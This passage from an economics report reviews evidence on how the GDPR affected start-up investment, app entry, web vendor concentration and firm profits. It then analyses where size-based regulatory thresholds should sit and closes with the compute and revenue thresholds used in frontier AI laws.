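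It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. In the June 2025 version, the fall in deals involving American investors reached 26% in the first ten months but had shrunk to about 15% by the end of 2019, which looks partly like investors getting used to a shock. The pandemic then disrupted venture funding everywhere, so the economists could not follow these start-ups any further.

Every EU country began to apply the GDPR on the same day, so the studies all rely on a single event. In the simpler comparisons, anything else that hurt European start-ups in mid-2018 would look like an effect of the law. The triple difference deals with this better, but it would still count as a loss any money that moved from data-heavy European start-ups to others in Europe.

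Jin and Wagman worked on all of these estimates, which all use Crunchbase data. Jia and Wagman acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy group. The replication files for the published study are public, so other economists can check how much the results depend on choices such as the statistical model that halved the estimated fall in 2018.

### Compliance cost, lost data or uncertainty

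Compliance cost is only one possible reason for the fall in deals. The law may also have made some products less profitable by restricting the data that start-ups sell or use for advertising, or it may have left investors unsure what it would require. Exempting start-ups from paperwork would not lift the restrictions on data and would do little to reduce investors' uncertainty.

If fixed costs were the main cause of the fall in deals, the smallest and youngest ventures should lose the most. A set-up cost of $50,000 is 3.5% of the median European round and 0.2% of the average one. The published results fit this only loosely, since ventures up to three years old lost 30.3% of their deals and ventures overall lost 26.1%. The 2018 working paper's results fit it badly, since deals fell by 29.5% for ventures at least nine years old, more than for the youngest, and didn't change significantly for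 those in between.

Investment fell more among data-related and consumer-facing ventures, which suggests that losing access to data contributed to the decline. But these ventures also have more compliance work, so the pattern can't separate the two effects. The early fall in consumer deals is a little more informative because it came before any firm had to comply. Investors may have expected these ventures' business models to suffer, although they could also have been anticipating compliance costs. To the extent that the law stopped investors from funding products that misuse personal data, the fall is partly what lawmakers intended.

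The best evidence that uncertainty contributed to the fall in investment is the difference between American and European investors. A start-up's compliance costs are the same whoever funds it, so cost alone can't easily explain why American-led rounds fell by 20.6% and European-led ones by 13.0%. An earlier version of the study, *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019), found that deals fell by 22.2% when the lead investor came from outside the EU, 15.8% when it came from another EU country and 12.1% when it came from the start-up's own country. Nearby investors probably know more about how the local regulator will enforce the law, but they may also have fewer good alternatives elsewhere, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

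Investors had reason to be unsure about GDPR in 2018. Courts had not yet tested much of the law, and Google, Facebook and Apple, whose platforms many start-ups depend on, announced their own compliance rules only around the date it took effect. This uncertainty should fade as regulators and courts settle the questions, which could explain why the effect shrank in 2019. A one-off set-up cost that most firms had paid by then could also explain it.

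The 9.3% fall among ventures that rely little on data and have a European lead investor is the one least explained by lost data or foreign investors' doubts. It is a rough guide to what compliance cost alone might do, but it could be too high or too low. Data-heavy ventures have more compliance work than these do, so cost may account for more of their losses. European investors were also uncertain about the law in 2018, so cost may account for less than 9.3% even here.

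## GDPR, app entry and market concentration

The venture studies cover only companies that look for outside investors. Many app developers are hobbyists who earn nothing from their apps, so even a small compliance cost might stop them. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around the time the GDPR began to apply, and that new app releases then fell by about half. Critics reply that Google deleted many of the missing apps itself.

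### What happened in the app store

Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. No public catalogue of apps exists, so they started with an incomplete list and kept adding the "similar apps" the store suggested, until the only suggestions not already on the list were new releases.

The store grew from 2.1 million apps in mid-2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then lost almost a million by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps normally left each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The apps that left had few users and together held about 3.3% of the market. Among apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others.

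New apps are harder to count, because the economists could see an app only once the store had suggested it. They found 44% of apps in the quarter of release, so the latest quarters would seem to have fewer new apps even if entry had not changed. They therefore compared the numbers of apps found within the same time after release, such as two quarters. On that basis, entry fell by 47.2% after GDPR took effect.

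They also surveyed about 650 German developers in October 2019, and 86% named administrative burdens as a problem. Developers mentioned the costs of extra staff, equipment and outside services, which are mostly fixed and so weigh most on a hobbyist with one app. But only 6.5% of developers had permanently deleted an app because of the GDPR, and 8.6% had decided not to launch one they had prepared. Those shares are far below the one-third of apps that exited and the 50% fall in new app entry, although the survey missed developers who had given up entirely.

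### Why lost entry matters more than exit

Before releasing an app, a developer can only estimate its revenue:

r = ρ + ε

Here ρ is the app's actual revenue and ε is the developer's error in predicting it. The developer releases the app if the predicted revenue, r, exceeds the cost of making it, C₀. The GDPR raises that cost to C₁ and lowers revenue by Δ, so the developer now releases the app only if r − Δ > C₁. Fewer apps meet this condition, and some of those that don't would have become popular.

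Exit works differently because the developer of an existing app already knows ρ. The developer will withdraw the app only if its remaining revenue, ρ − Δ, doesn't cover the cost of making it comply, so the apps removed are those with few users.

Suppose developers release 1,000 apps a quarter and 50 become hits. If developers could tell in advance which ones, a rule that halved entry would remove 500 flops and leave all 50 hits. If nobody could tell, it would remove 25 hits. The app store looked more like the second case. Entry fell by 47.2%, while the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0% and the number that reached 10,000 fell by 43.7%.

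Janßen and colleagues then estimated the loss of consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay. They used a nested logit model, in which each user picks the most attractive app or none. The parameter σ measures how easily one app replaces another, from 0 (each app adds a lot of variety, as in a plain logit model) to 1 (apps are interchangeable). They estimated σ at 0.36 from how apps' market shares changed with the number of apps in the store.

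If a random fraction n of the apps remains, the model implies that surplus falls to roughly n^(1−σ) of its old level. With n = 0.528 and σ = 0.36, this is 0.528^0.64, or about 0.66, a loss of a third. The full calculation gives 32%, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Baseline: σ = 0.36, success unpredictable | 32% |
| Apps replace each other less easily (σ = 0.25) | about 34% |
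| Apps replace each other more easily (σ = 0.75) | about 13% |
| A third of apps disappear instead of 47.2% | about 20% |
| Developers can predict success slightly | 17.5% |

In the last row, the correlation between a developer's forecast and the app's success is only 0.12, which is enough to explain why hits fell less than entry. Janßen and colleagues prefer the baseline because total usage of new apps, measured by their number of ratings, fell by 45.3%, almost as much as entry. But the evidence on hits supports the lower figure. Both figures are long-run estimates, which would apply only once apps released after the GDPR had replaced all the older ones.

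The economists value the baseline loss at $28.74 per user a year, and the benefit of less intrusive apps at between $1.13 and $11.25. They don't put much weight on the dollar value of the loss, because most apps are free and they had no good way to estimate how users respond to prices. The comparison also leaves out the GDPR's benefits outside apps. Johnson's (2023) literature review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, cites a survey in which Polish students valued four of the law's data rights at €6.50 a month, or €78 a year. People often overstate what they would pay in such surveys, but the result shows that the GDPR's total effect could be a gain or a loss.

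### Google's own removals

Kollnig and Binns (2022), computer scientists at Oxford, objected in *Response* that the app study has no control group. The GDPR covers any developer with users in the EU, so Janßen and colleagues mostly compared the store before and after the law. They also compared app exits by where developers were based. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. The share was between 37.7% and 50% for six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. They conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but the same pattern would appear if Google had deleted apps regardless of where they came from.

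Apple's store, which Kollnig and Binns consider the natural control group, had no comparable drop. Its total stayed level in the first half of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million apps in the third quarter, continuing an earlier decline. Apple charges developers $99 a year, so abandoned apps drop out. Google charges $25 once, so ten years of abandoned apps had built up by 2018. According to Kollnig and Binns, Google first removed outdated apps on a large scale that year.

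On 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, 116,654 apps disappeared from Google's store. A drop of that size in a single day looks more like one decision by Google than thousands of decisions by developers. Another half a million apps had gone by the end of April. The total then held steady for some weeks before falling by a further 750,000 between 19 May and October. The study does not include the number of apps that Google removed.

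Some patterns that Janßen and colleagues attribute to the GDPR also fit a clean-up by Google. The apps that left had received few updates, as expected if Google was deleting outdated ones. Apps that requested sensitive permissions left more often, and Google had threatened to remove apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

The reply also has a weakness, because it relies partly on a rule Google announced in December 2017 that required apps to support a recent version of Android. One article that Kollnig and Binns cite describes the rule as covering new and updated apps, and a forum post they cite dates it to late 2018. Such a rule can't easily explain why dormant apps vanished in March and April. Google may well have removed them for other reasons, but Kollnig and Binns don't have a count of its removals either.

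The May 2022 version of the app study answers part of the criticism. It says that Google's 2017 rule on privacy policies came too early to explain the exits and its stricter reviews of new apps in 2019 came too late, but it doesn't discuss a clean-up in 2018. It also shows that new releases halved on both Google's and Apple's stores, and Google's deletions can't explain the fall on Apple's store. Kollnig and Binns discuss Apple's total number of apps but not its new releases, so their reply is much stronger on exit than on entry. The study is still a working paper. Kesler, a co-author, lists it on his website with a 2023 date and the original paper number, and no public version adds data on Google's removals.

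The fall in entry may have other causes. Releases on both stores began to decline after mid-2017, but developers hardly discussed the GDPR before 2018, according to the economists' count of forum posts. Releases on Google's store kept falling, to about 60,000 a quarter in 2020. If the GDPR caused only half of the 47.2% fall, the formula above gives a long-run loss of about 16% of consumer surplus, even when success is unpredictable.

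Evidence from other sectors points to a smaller effect on entry. Johnson's review cites a British study by Koutroumpis and colleagues, who compared sectors under more and less scrutiny from the privacy regulator. Entry fell by 12% and exit rose by 13% in the more scrutinised sectors, relative to the others. Some apps may have gained from the law. Li, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a notable increase in top foreign apps in the EU after the GDPR, and argue that privacy rules can increase demand for foreign products by easing consumers' worries. That result concerns successful apps, so it is compatible with a loss of small ones.

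### Websites and their vendors

The GDPR also changed which suppliers existing firms used. Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and these vendors often receive visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR applied and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. About three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

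Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of vendors' percentage market shares. Ten equal vendors give 10 × 10² = 1,000, five equal vendors give 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. A vendor's market share here is its share of all links between websites and vendors, not its share of revenue.

| Type of vendor | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by end of 2018 |
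|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the overall increase in concentration. Without them, the index would have fallen by 6.2%. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook both lost business in absolute terms, and Facebook's reach fell from 49.8% to 45.0% of sites, but smaller vendors lost more.

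Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large vendors because these had better products or seemed legally safer. Compliance work alone should have favoured smaller vendors, because Google and Facebook stayed out of the industry's shared system for passing on users' consent in 2018 and websites had to send each of them a separate signal. Fear of fines also seems to have mattered. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share, perhaps because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, however little of it comes from Europe.

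The study has only one scan from before the law and no control group, so the sudden drop is better evidence than the later recovery. Vendor use had already been growing by about 6% a year, and regulators didn't fine websites over these practices until the end of 2020, so sites had little reason to keep their vendor lists short. According to Johnson's review, vendor use fell and concentration rose again around a French enforcement deadline in April 2021, so the 2018 changes are less likely to have been a coincidence.

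### Data use and profits in existing firms

Firms' use of their own data did not recover in the same way. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing, relative to the American firms. The effect grew over time, according to Johnson's review.

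Demirer and colleagues estimate that GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data, but that this raised firms' total production costs by only 0.1–0.6%, because data is a small share of most firms' costs. In the model C = F + v·s, the rise in the cost of data is an increase in v, because a fixed cost would give firms no reason to store less data. Fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, are additional.

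Spending surveys suggest that a substantial part of GDPR compliance costs is fixed. Johnson's review cites an estimate that Fortune 500 companies would spend $7.8 billion on compliance, or about $15.6 million each, and a survey in which 74% of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000. Spending $100,000 takes 1% of revenue for a firm with $10 million in sales, while $15.6 million is 0.16% for one with $10 billion. MIT Sloan cites a much higher survey figure for small and mid-sized firms, $1.7 million, so the amounts are uncertain.

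Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, estimated the GDPR's effect on profits and sales worldwide. An earlier version, which Johnson's review describes, covered almost 700,000 firms in 61 countries and 34 industries. It used trade data to calculate what share of each industry's output goes to the EU. If the GDPR hurts firms, an industry that sells 30% of its output there should do worse after 2018 than one that sells 3%. This method doesn't need a comparison group of firms unaffected by the law but, like the venture studies, can't rule out that other shocks to Europe caused the results. Profits and sales did worse the more firms were exposed to the EU, and small firms suffered more than large ones.

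Koski and Valmari, also in Johnson's review, compared nearly 267,000 European and American firms. They found no significant change in profit margins overall, but a 1.9% fall in data-intensive sectors. Smaller firms again did worse. The evidence on innovation is less consistent. In a survey of German firms, 35.0% said data protection rules hampered their innovation. Both positive and negative effects seemed to become more common as firms got larger. Large firms may have more projects for the rules to affect, so this pattern doesn't show that their burden is heavier.

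### How consent can favour large firms

Small firms can lose from privacy rules even if compliance costs every firm the same. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker showed how in a 2015 model of rules that require users' consent. Giving consent takes time and attention, and a user who consents to a company with many services can use all of them, while the same effort gives access to only one service from a specialist.

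Suppose a user would pay $1 to avoid reading and accepting a consent request. A large portal offers ten services worth 50 cents each, so the user gains $4 by consenting. A specialist has a better version of one of them, worth 80 cents. The user would try it if there were no request to read, but an improvement of 30 cents doesn't justify another $1 of effort. If the specialist charged for its service, it could win the user by cutting its price by 70 cents, but a free service funded by advertising has no price to cut.

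Compliance budgets don't show this disadvantage, because users bear the cost. Exempting small firms from paperwork wouldn't remove it either.

Johnson and colleagues tested whether consent explains vendor concentration. Concentration rose by 19.8% among websites with a tool for cookie notices or consent requests and by 16.5% among those without one, so consent seems to have played little part. But a survey of 1,000 popular sites in 2018 found that none listed its vendors on the first consent screen, so users rarely faced the choice that would favour well-known names. Consent may still favour larger websites, as Johnson's review cites indirect evidence that smaller sites persuade fewer visitors to consent.

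### Compliance cost, lost data and platform decisions

On this evidence, compliance cost probably explains part of the fall in new apps but little of the concentration among vendors. How much it contributed to the lost profits is unknown.

The causes of app exits after the GDPR are hard to separate. Before the law, about 4% of apps left Google Play in a normal quarter (100,000 of roughly 2.8 million). Among apps that requested no sensitive permissions, 15.6% left within a quarter of the law taking effect. Most of these apps probably had little personal data to lose, so compliance costs, fear of fines or Google's clean-up must explain most of the increase. The higher exit rate among apps with sensitive permissions could reflect lost data, heavier compliance work or Google's privacy rules.

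The developer survey is better evidence that compliance costs matter even when developers lose no data. Of the developers surveyed, 62.4% collected no personal data, and 86% complained of administrative burdens. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% collected no personal data but still complained of these burdens. Fixed costs therefore probably deterred some new apps, though the survey responses don't establish how many.

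Losing data also costs firms less than the amount of missing data suggests. Aridor, Che and Salz (2020), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that handles data for travel websites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could track the rest for longer and they were worth more to advertisers, which made up for some of the loss.

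Better data could separate these causes. Consent rates by website size would directly test the model of Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker. The paperwork relief that EU negotiators agreed in June 2026 could also help, because it leaves the limits on data use in place. If the newly exempt firms' profits or investment improved relative to those of slightly larger firms, lower compliance costs would be the most likely reason. A lack of improvement would be less informative, because record-keeping is only part of the compliance work.

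The most useful evidence on the app store would be Google's own records, which should show whether each app that left in 2018 was withdrawn by its developer or deleted by Google, and on what grounds. Kollnig and Binns want platforms to publish statistics on such removals. Economists could then subtract Google's deletions from the 1.1 million exits above the normal rate to see how many the GDPR could have caused.

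## How firms respond to size thresholds and where a line should go

The EU's June 2026 deal on GDPR record-keeping moves the "cliff-edge" to a larger firm size, where growing firms will face the same jump in duties. How much that matters depends on the size of the jump and on how many firms would otherwise have crossed the line.

### A formula for the line

Bradford works out which firms to exempt by comparing a regulation's cost with its benefit at each firm size. The cost is F + v·s, as in the basic model. He argues that the benefit usually grows with size, since a minimum wage does more good at a firm with 1,000 workers than at a firm with five. If the public benefit is b per unit of size, the rule is worth applying where

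b·s > F + v·s

and the line belongs at

s* = F/(b − v)

Each extra unit of size adds b − v of net benefit, so s* is the size at which that net benefit covers the fixed cost. In the first worked example, F = $500,000 and v = 0.2% of revenue. If the rule's benefit is worth 1% of revenue, the line is $500,000/0.008, or $62.5 million. A firm of that size pays $625,000 to comply, and the public gains $625,000. At $10 million in revenue, the rule would cost $520,000 and produce $100,000 in benefits, while at $1 billion it would cost $2.5 million and produce $10 million in benefits.

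The answer depends heavily on b:

| Benefit as a share of revenue | Where the line belongs |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | $500 million |
| 0.5% | about $167 million |
| 1% | $62.5 million |
| 2% | about $28 million |
| 0.2% or less | No firm should have to comply |

Regulators rarely know the benefit this precisely. Bradford cites two economists who call most benefit estimates for social regulation "guesstimates". Regulators can use the formula to show that a proposed line is wrong by a factor of ten, but not to choose between $50 million and $80 million.

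Exemptions also cost money, because regulators must police them and firms must find out whether they qualify. If this comes to $100,000 a year for each exempt firm, an exemption is worthwhile only when it saves more than that, and the line in the example falls to $50 million.

Economists had studied the same trade-off before Bradford. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled a government that taxes harmful activity when the tax is costly to collect. They showed that when compliance has economies of scale, lighter rules for small firms can, in some circumstances, make some people better off and nobody worse off. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, weighed the revenue from taxing a firm against the cost of collecting it. Brashares, Knittel and colleagues (2014), in *Calculating the Optimal Small Business Exemption Threshold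 for a U.S. VAT*, put the best threshold for a 10% American value-added tax at $200,000 in taxable sales, where a business would owe at most $20,000 a year.

The formula suits taxes best, because a tax clearly raises about the same amount per dollar of sales from small and large firms. In *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, a staff paper for an Australian government commission, Bickerdyke and Lattimore (1997) are confident of this for taxes but see "great uncertainty" about how the benefits of other rules vary with firm size.

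### What a cliff costs

The formula treats each firm's size as fixed, but firms can choose to stay small. An exempt firm with $62.5 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin earns $6.25 million. If it sells slightly more, it has to pay $625,000 a year to comply, and its profit drops to about $5.6 million. To get back to where it was, it needs revenue R such that

0.10·R − 0.002·R − $500,000 = $6,250,000

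which gives R of about $68.9 million. The firm gains nothing from growth until it has added $6.4 million in revenue, or about 10%. At 3% growth a year, that takes more than three years.

At any line set by the formula, a firm must grow by b/(m − v) to recover the profit it loses by crossing, where m is its profit margin. The fixed cost F does not affect this figure, because a higher F raises the line in proportion. A firm with a 5% margin must grow by 21%, and one with a 20% margin by only 5%. Low-margin businesses such as wholesalers therefore have the most reason to stay below the line.

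*Optimal regulation with exemptions* (Kaplow 2019) shows that it can do some good when firms stop growing at a size threshold, though most economists regard this as waste. In the model, firms differ in efficiency, and everything they produce causes some harm, though less if they follow the rule. The most efficient firms grow large and comply, the least efficient would stay small even without the rule, and those in between cluster at the threshold.

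One firm's owners would do equally well with $68.9 million in revenue under the rule or $62.5 million without it, so the firm's choice affects everyone else only by changing the harm it does. If an unregulated firm does harm worth 3% of its revenue and the rule cuts that to 2%, shrinking to avoid the rule raises harm from $1.4 million to $1.9 million. But if the rule cuts harm from 15% to 14%, shrinking lowers harm from $9.6 million to $9.4 million, because the firm produces less. When the rule cuts harm by one percentage point, shrinking leaves total harm unchanged if unregulated harm is about 11% of revenue.

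Contrary to the simple formula, Kaplow concludes that higher compliance costs don't always justify a higher threshold, and that it can be best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is. An exemption also keeps firms in business that couldn't survive under the rule, and their output may do more harm than it is worth.

These results matter most for very harmful activities. Kaplow also assumes that prices stay the same when firms cut back, but customers might buy from another polluter, which would shrink the gain. For most paperwork rules, where a firm's output is worth far more than any harm it does, clustering is probably wasteful.

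### France's 50-employee line

France provides the clearest evidence of firms avoiding a size threshold. Once a firm has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of the firm's payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013) counted 416 manufacturers with exactly 49 employees and only 160 with 50.

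Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen later extended the data in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012) to 1995–2007 and revised their estimates. The number of firms normally falls with size along a smooth curve, a power law. In the revised version, French firms depart from this curve, with a bulge just below 50 employees and a gap just above. Beyond the gap, the curve resumes its normal slope but at a lower level, which suggests that the rules also shrink firms far above the line. The economists estimated the extra cost per worker from the size of that drop.

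They found that the rules work like a 2.3% tax on labour. A firm with 50 workers pays as if it had about 51, and one with 1,000 pays as if it had 1,023. The fixed part of the cost mattered much less.

This undercuts the usual case for the exemption. If a rule's cost is nearly all variable, F and s* are both close to zero, so the rule is worth applying either to almost every firm or to none. But the estimate comes from firms near and above 50 employees, and a fixed cost too small to notice at that size could still be heavy for a firm of five.

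The loss to the French economy depends on whether wages can fall. Firms above the line hire fewer people, and if wages can fall, smaller firms take on some of the workers at lower pay. In that case the rules cost about 1.3% of GDP. Small firms' profits rise by about 7%, while large firms' profits and total wages fall by more than 1%. But the minimum wage and strong unions keep French wages from falling far enough, so some workers end up unemployed, and Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss at 3.4% of GDP.

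These figures come from a model that counts the rules' costs but not their benefits, so they leave out any value workers get from a works council or a safer workplace. They are also sensitive to the data and method, since the implicit tax was 1.3% in the 2013 version, but the clustering itself is not in doubt.

The line may also discourage innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of French firms that innovate dips just below 50 employees. Firms near the line might differ from the rest in many ways, so the economists also studied how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms usually innovated more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the line.

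Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules cut total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms above the 50-employee threshold, which innovate less because the rules act like a tax on whatever they gain by growing. Softening the jump at the threshold would therefore recover only part of the loss.

The loss may also be less serious than 5.7% suggests, because the effect appears only in minor patents, not in those that other inventors cite often or whose text is unusually novel. A firm that expects to cross the threshold anyway has reason to attempt an innovation big enough to take it well past. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Aghion and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which innovation rose after the government relaxed a size-based labour rule, and American studies in which stronger protection against dismissal increased innovation.

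### Tiers, tapers, grace periods and affiliates

A cliff is the simplest design, and lawmakers can soften it in several ways, such as by applying a lighter version of the rule to smaller firms. Suppose the light version of the rule in the example had a fixed cost of $50,000, a variable cost of 0.1% of revenue and a benefit of 0.6% of revenue. By the formula, it would be worthwhile from $10 million in revenue. The full version's extra benefit would exceed its extra cost only above $150 million.

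| Line | Jump in yearly cost | Extra revenue needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Single line at $62.5 million | $625,000 | $6.4 million (10%) |
| Two tiers: light rules from $10 million | $60,000 | $0.6 million (6%) |
| Two tiers: full rules from $150 million | $600,000 | $6.1 million (4%) |

The two tiers give firms less reason to stop growing and extend some protection to customers of firms between $10 million and $62.5 million. But a growing firm now faces two jumps in compliance costs, and these add up if many laws set their own thresholds. Garicano and colleagues contrast France with Portugal, where labour law has many thresholds and firms don't clearly cluster at any of them. Economists who modelled Portugal's rules still estimated substantial productivity losses. A tiered system may therefore do harm even if firms don't cluster at any one threshold.

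Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, informality, and partitions of compliance*, find that choosing the best threshold becomes considerably more complex when firms face several obligations at once, and that the best thresholds are generally higher when some firms evade the rules.

A taper increases a firm's duties gradually. If the cost in the example rose evenly from zero at $62.5 million to the full $750,000 at $125 million, each extra dollar of revenue would add 1.2 cents of compliance cost against 10 cents of profit, so no firm would have a reason to stop growing. Tapering is easy for a charge per employee or per tonne, which can apply only to the units above the line. The US Affordable Care Act partly does this. It set a penalty of $2,000 per full-time employee for firms with about 50 or more that offer no health insurance, but left out the first 30. A firm with 51 would owe $42,000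 instead of $102,000. Leaving out the first 50 would have cut the bill to $2,000.

Fixed costs are much harder to taper, because a firm can't buy a tenth of an audit for a tenth of the price. The government could refund a share of the bill that shrinks as firms grow, but taxpayers would then pay for the refund.

Grace periods help firms that grow quickly. If the firm at $62.5 million has two years before the rule applies and grows by 20% a year, its revenue will be $90 million when it has to comply. Its profit after compliance will be about $8.3 million, well above the $6.25 million it earned at the line. If it grows by 2% a year, it will reach only $65 million and earn about $5.9 million, so it would still do better to stay at $62.5 million. A grace period also protects a firm that crosses the line in one unusually good year. The drawback is that the rule offers no protection at fast-growing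 firms for two years, the period when Jackson thinks fraud is most likely.

All these designs fail if a firm can split itself up. A company with $100 million in revenue would save $700,000 a year by becoming two companies with $50 million each. Lawmakers can prevent this by adding up the revenue of all companies under common control, though regulators then have to trace who owns what.

Counting affiliates toward a firm's size can also make a rule fit the risk better. American workplace safety regulators decide how strictly to treat a site by the site's own size, regardless of who owns it. RAND researchers found fewer deaths at small firms' sites than at same-sized sites owned by mid-sized companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief*. A 20-person depot owned by a larger company may therefore need more attention than an independent business with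 20 workers.

An exemption can also discourage mergers that would benefit the public. In Bradford's example, a rule costs each of five small firms 100 and produces a benefit of 90 per firm, so exempting them looks right. If they merged, the combined company would pay 350 to comply, and the total benefit would still be 450. Even if merging cost 50, the public would gain 50, but the exemption removes the firms' reason to merge.

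Bickerdyke and Lattimore prefer to reduce the fixed cost, for example by letting small firms deal with several regulators in one place. Unlike an exemption, this doesn't weaken the rule's standard. If it halved F to $250,000, the formula's line would fall from $62.5 million to $31.25 million, and the rule would become worth applying to firms between those sizes.

### Where harm does not grow with size

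The formula fails if a rule's benefit isn't proportional to the firm's size. Suppose a laboratory with 20 staff handles dangerous pathogens, and an outbreak would do $10 billion of damage. A safety rule that cuts the yearly chance of an outbreak by one in 10,000 is worth $1 million a year, whatever the laboratory earns.

The next table keeps F at $500,000 and v at 0.2% of revenue and changes only how the benefit grows:

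| How the benefit grows with revenue | Where the rule is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| In proportion (1% of revenue) | Above $62.5 million |
| With the square root of revenue ($625,000 at $62.5 million) | Between $62.5 million and $1 billion |
| Not at all ($1 million at every firm) | Below $250 million |

In the last row, the usual exemption for small firms is backwards, because they are the ones the rule should cover. The upper limits arise because the variable cost keeps rising after the benefit has levelled off. For the largest firms, it would be better to drop the parts of the rule whose cost grows with size and keep the rest.

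The square-root row is one way to express the legal scholar Richard Pierce's claim that small firms cause a disproportionate share of harm. Bradford replies that some exemption still makes sense, because the benefit of regulating a firm falls to zero as the firm shrinks, while the fixed cost of compliance doesn't. That argument holds for wages and factory smoke but not for the pathogen laboratory. Small firms do sometimes cause more than their share of harm. Kaplow cites China's decision to close small businesses that caused a hugely disproportionate amount of water pollution. Bickerdyke and Lattimore add that an exemption can make things worse by shifting production from clean large firms to dirtier small ones.

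Small firms can also be harder to police. Basu and Dixit (2017), in *Too Small to Regulate*, imagine 100 burger shops that can double their profit by breaking a food rule. If each shop is independent, the most it can lose is its own profit, so the government must inspect about half of them to deter cheating. If one company owns all 100 and any violation costs it the profit from every shop, a single inspector is enough. Courts would probably not allow such a harsh penalty, so the real difference in inspection needs is smaller. Even so, the cost of inspection belongs in F, which favours a higher line.

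Small firms' inability to pay is also a reason not to exempt them. Kaplow notes that fines and lawsuits deter small firms less because they may not have the money to pay. Economists often give this as a reason to regulate a danger in advance instead of relying on lawsuits after an accident, and it applies most strongly to the firms that exemptions leave out.

The fact that a rule would put a small firm out of business is also not enough to justify an exemption. Suppose the pathogen laboratory is worth $200,000 a year to its owners and customers, and complying would cost more than that. The laboratory would close, and the public would lose $200,000 of value but avoid $1 million of expected damage, so Bradford's analysis would not support exempting it.

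When harm depends on something other than the size of the business, he advises measuring that instead. He would base a pollution exemption on the amount a factory discharges, or on its sales if discharges are hard to measure and rise with sales. For a ten-person company with a million medical records, the relevant size is the number of records. If protecting each record is worth $1 a year and the rule costs $500,000 regardless of how many records a company holds, the threshold should be 500,000 records.

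## Thresholds in frontier AI laws and whom they cover

Bradford advises lawmakers to base an exemption on whatever causes the harm, and frontier AI laws roughly do so. They start with training compute, a property of the model, and then use the developer's revenue or spending to determine who has the heavier duties. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws. As of early December 2026, the US Congress was considering several bills but had passed none.

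### Why laws start from training compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers on huge amounts of data, which takes a vast amount of arithmetic. If a company trains on 20,000 chips, each doing 500 trillion useful operations a second, the chips together do 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations after about 116 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $111 million.

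Besides tracking capability and sparing small developers, a compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it.

California and New York count the operations used in later modifications as well as in the original training run, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune is therefore above a threshold of 10^26. It is less clear whether a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model must count the original training run. If it must, the laws would cover far more small firms than legislators seem to have intended.

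The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market at the time had used that much compute, and Maldonado sees "no strong technical basis" for the definitions that rely on it.

### Three state laws with the same lines

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set the threshold for coverage at 10^26 FLOP and the threshold for the strictest duties at $500 million in annual revenue. All three laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, which California and New York define as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

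Under SB 53, any company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. When it releases one, it must publish a transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also can't retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

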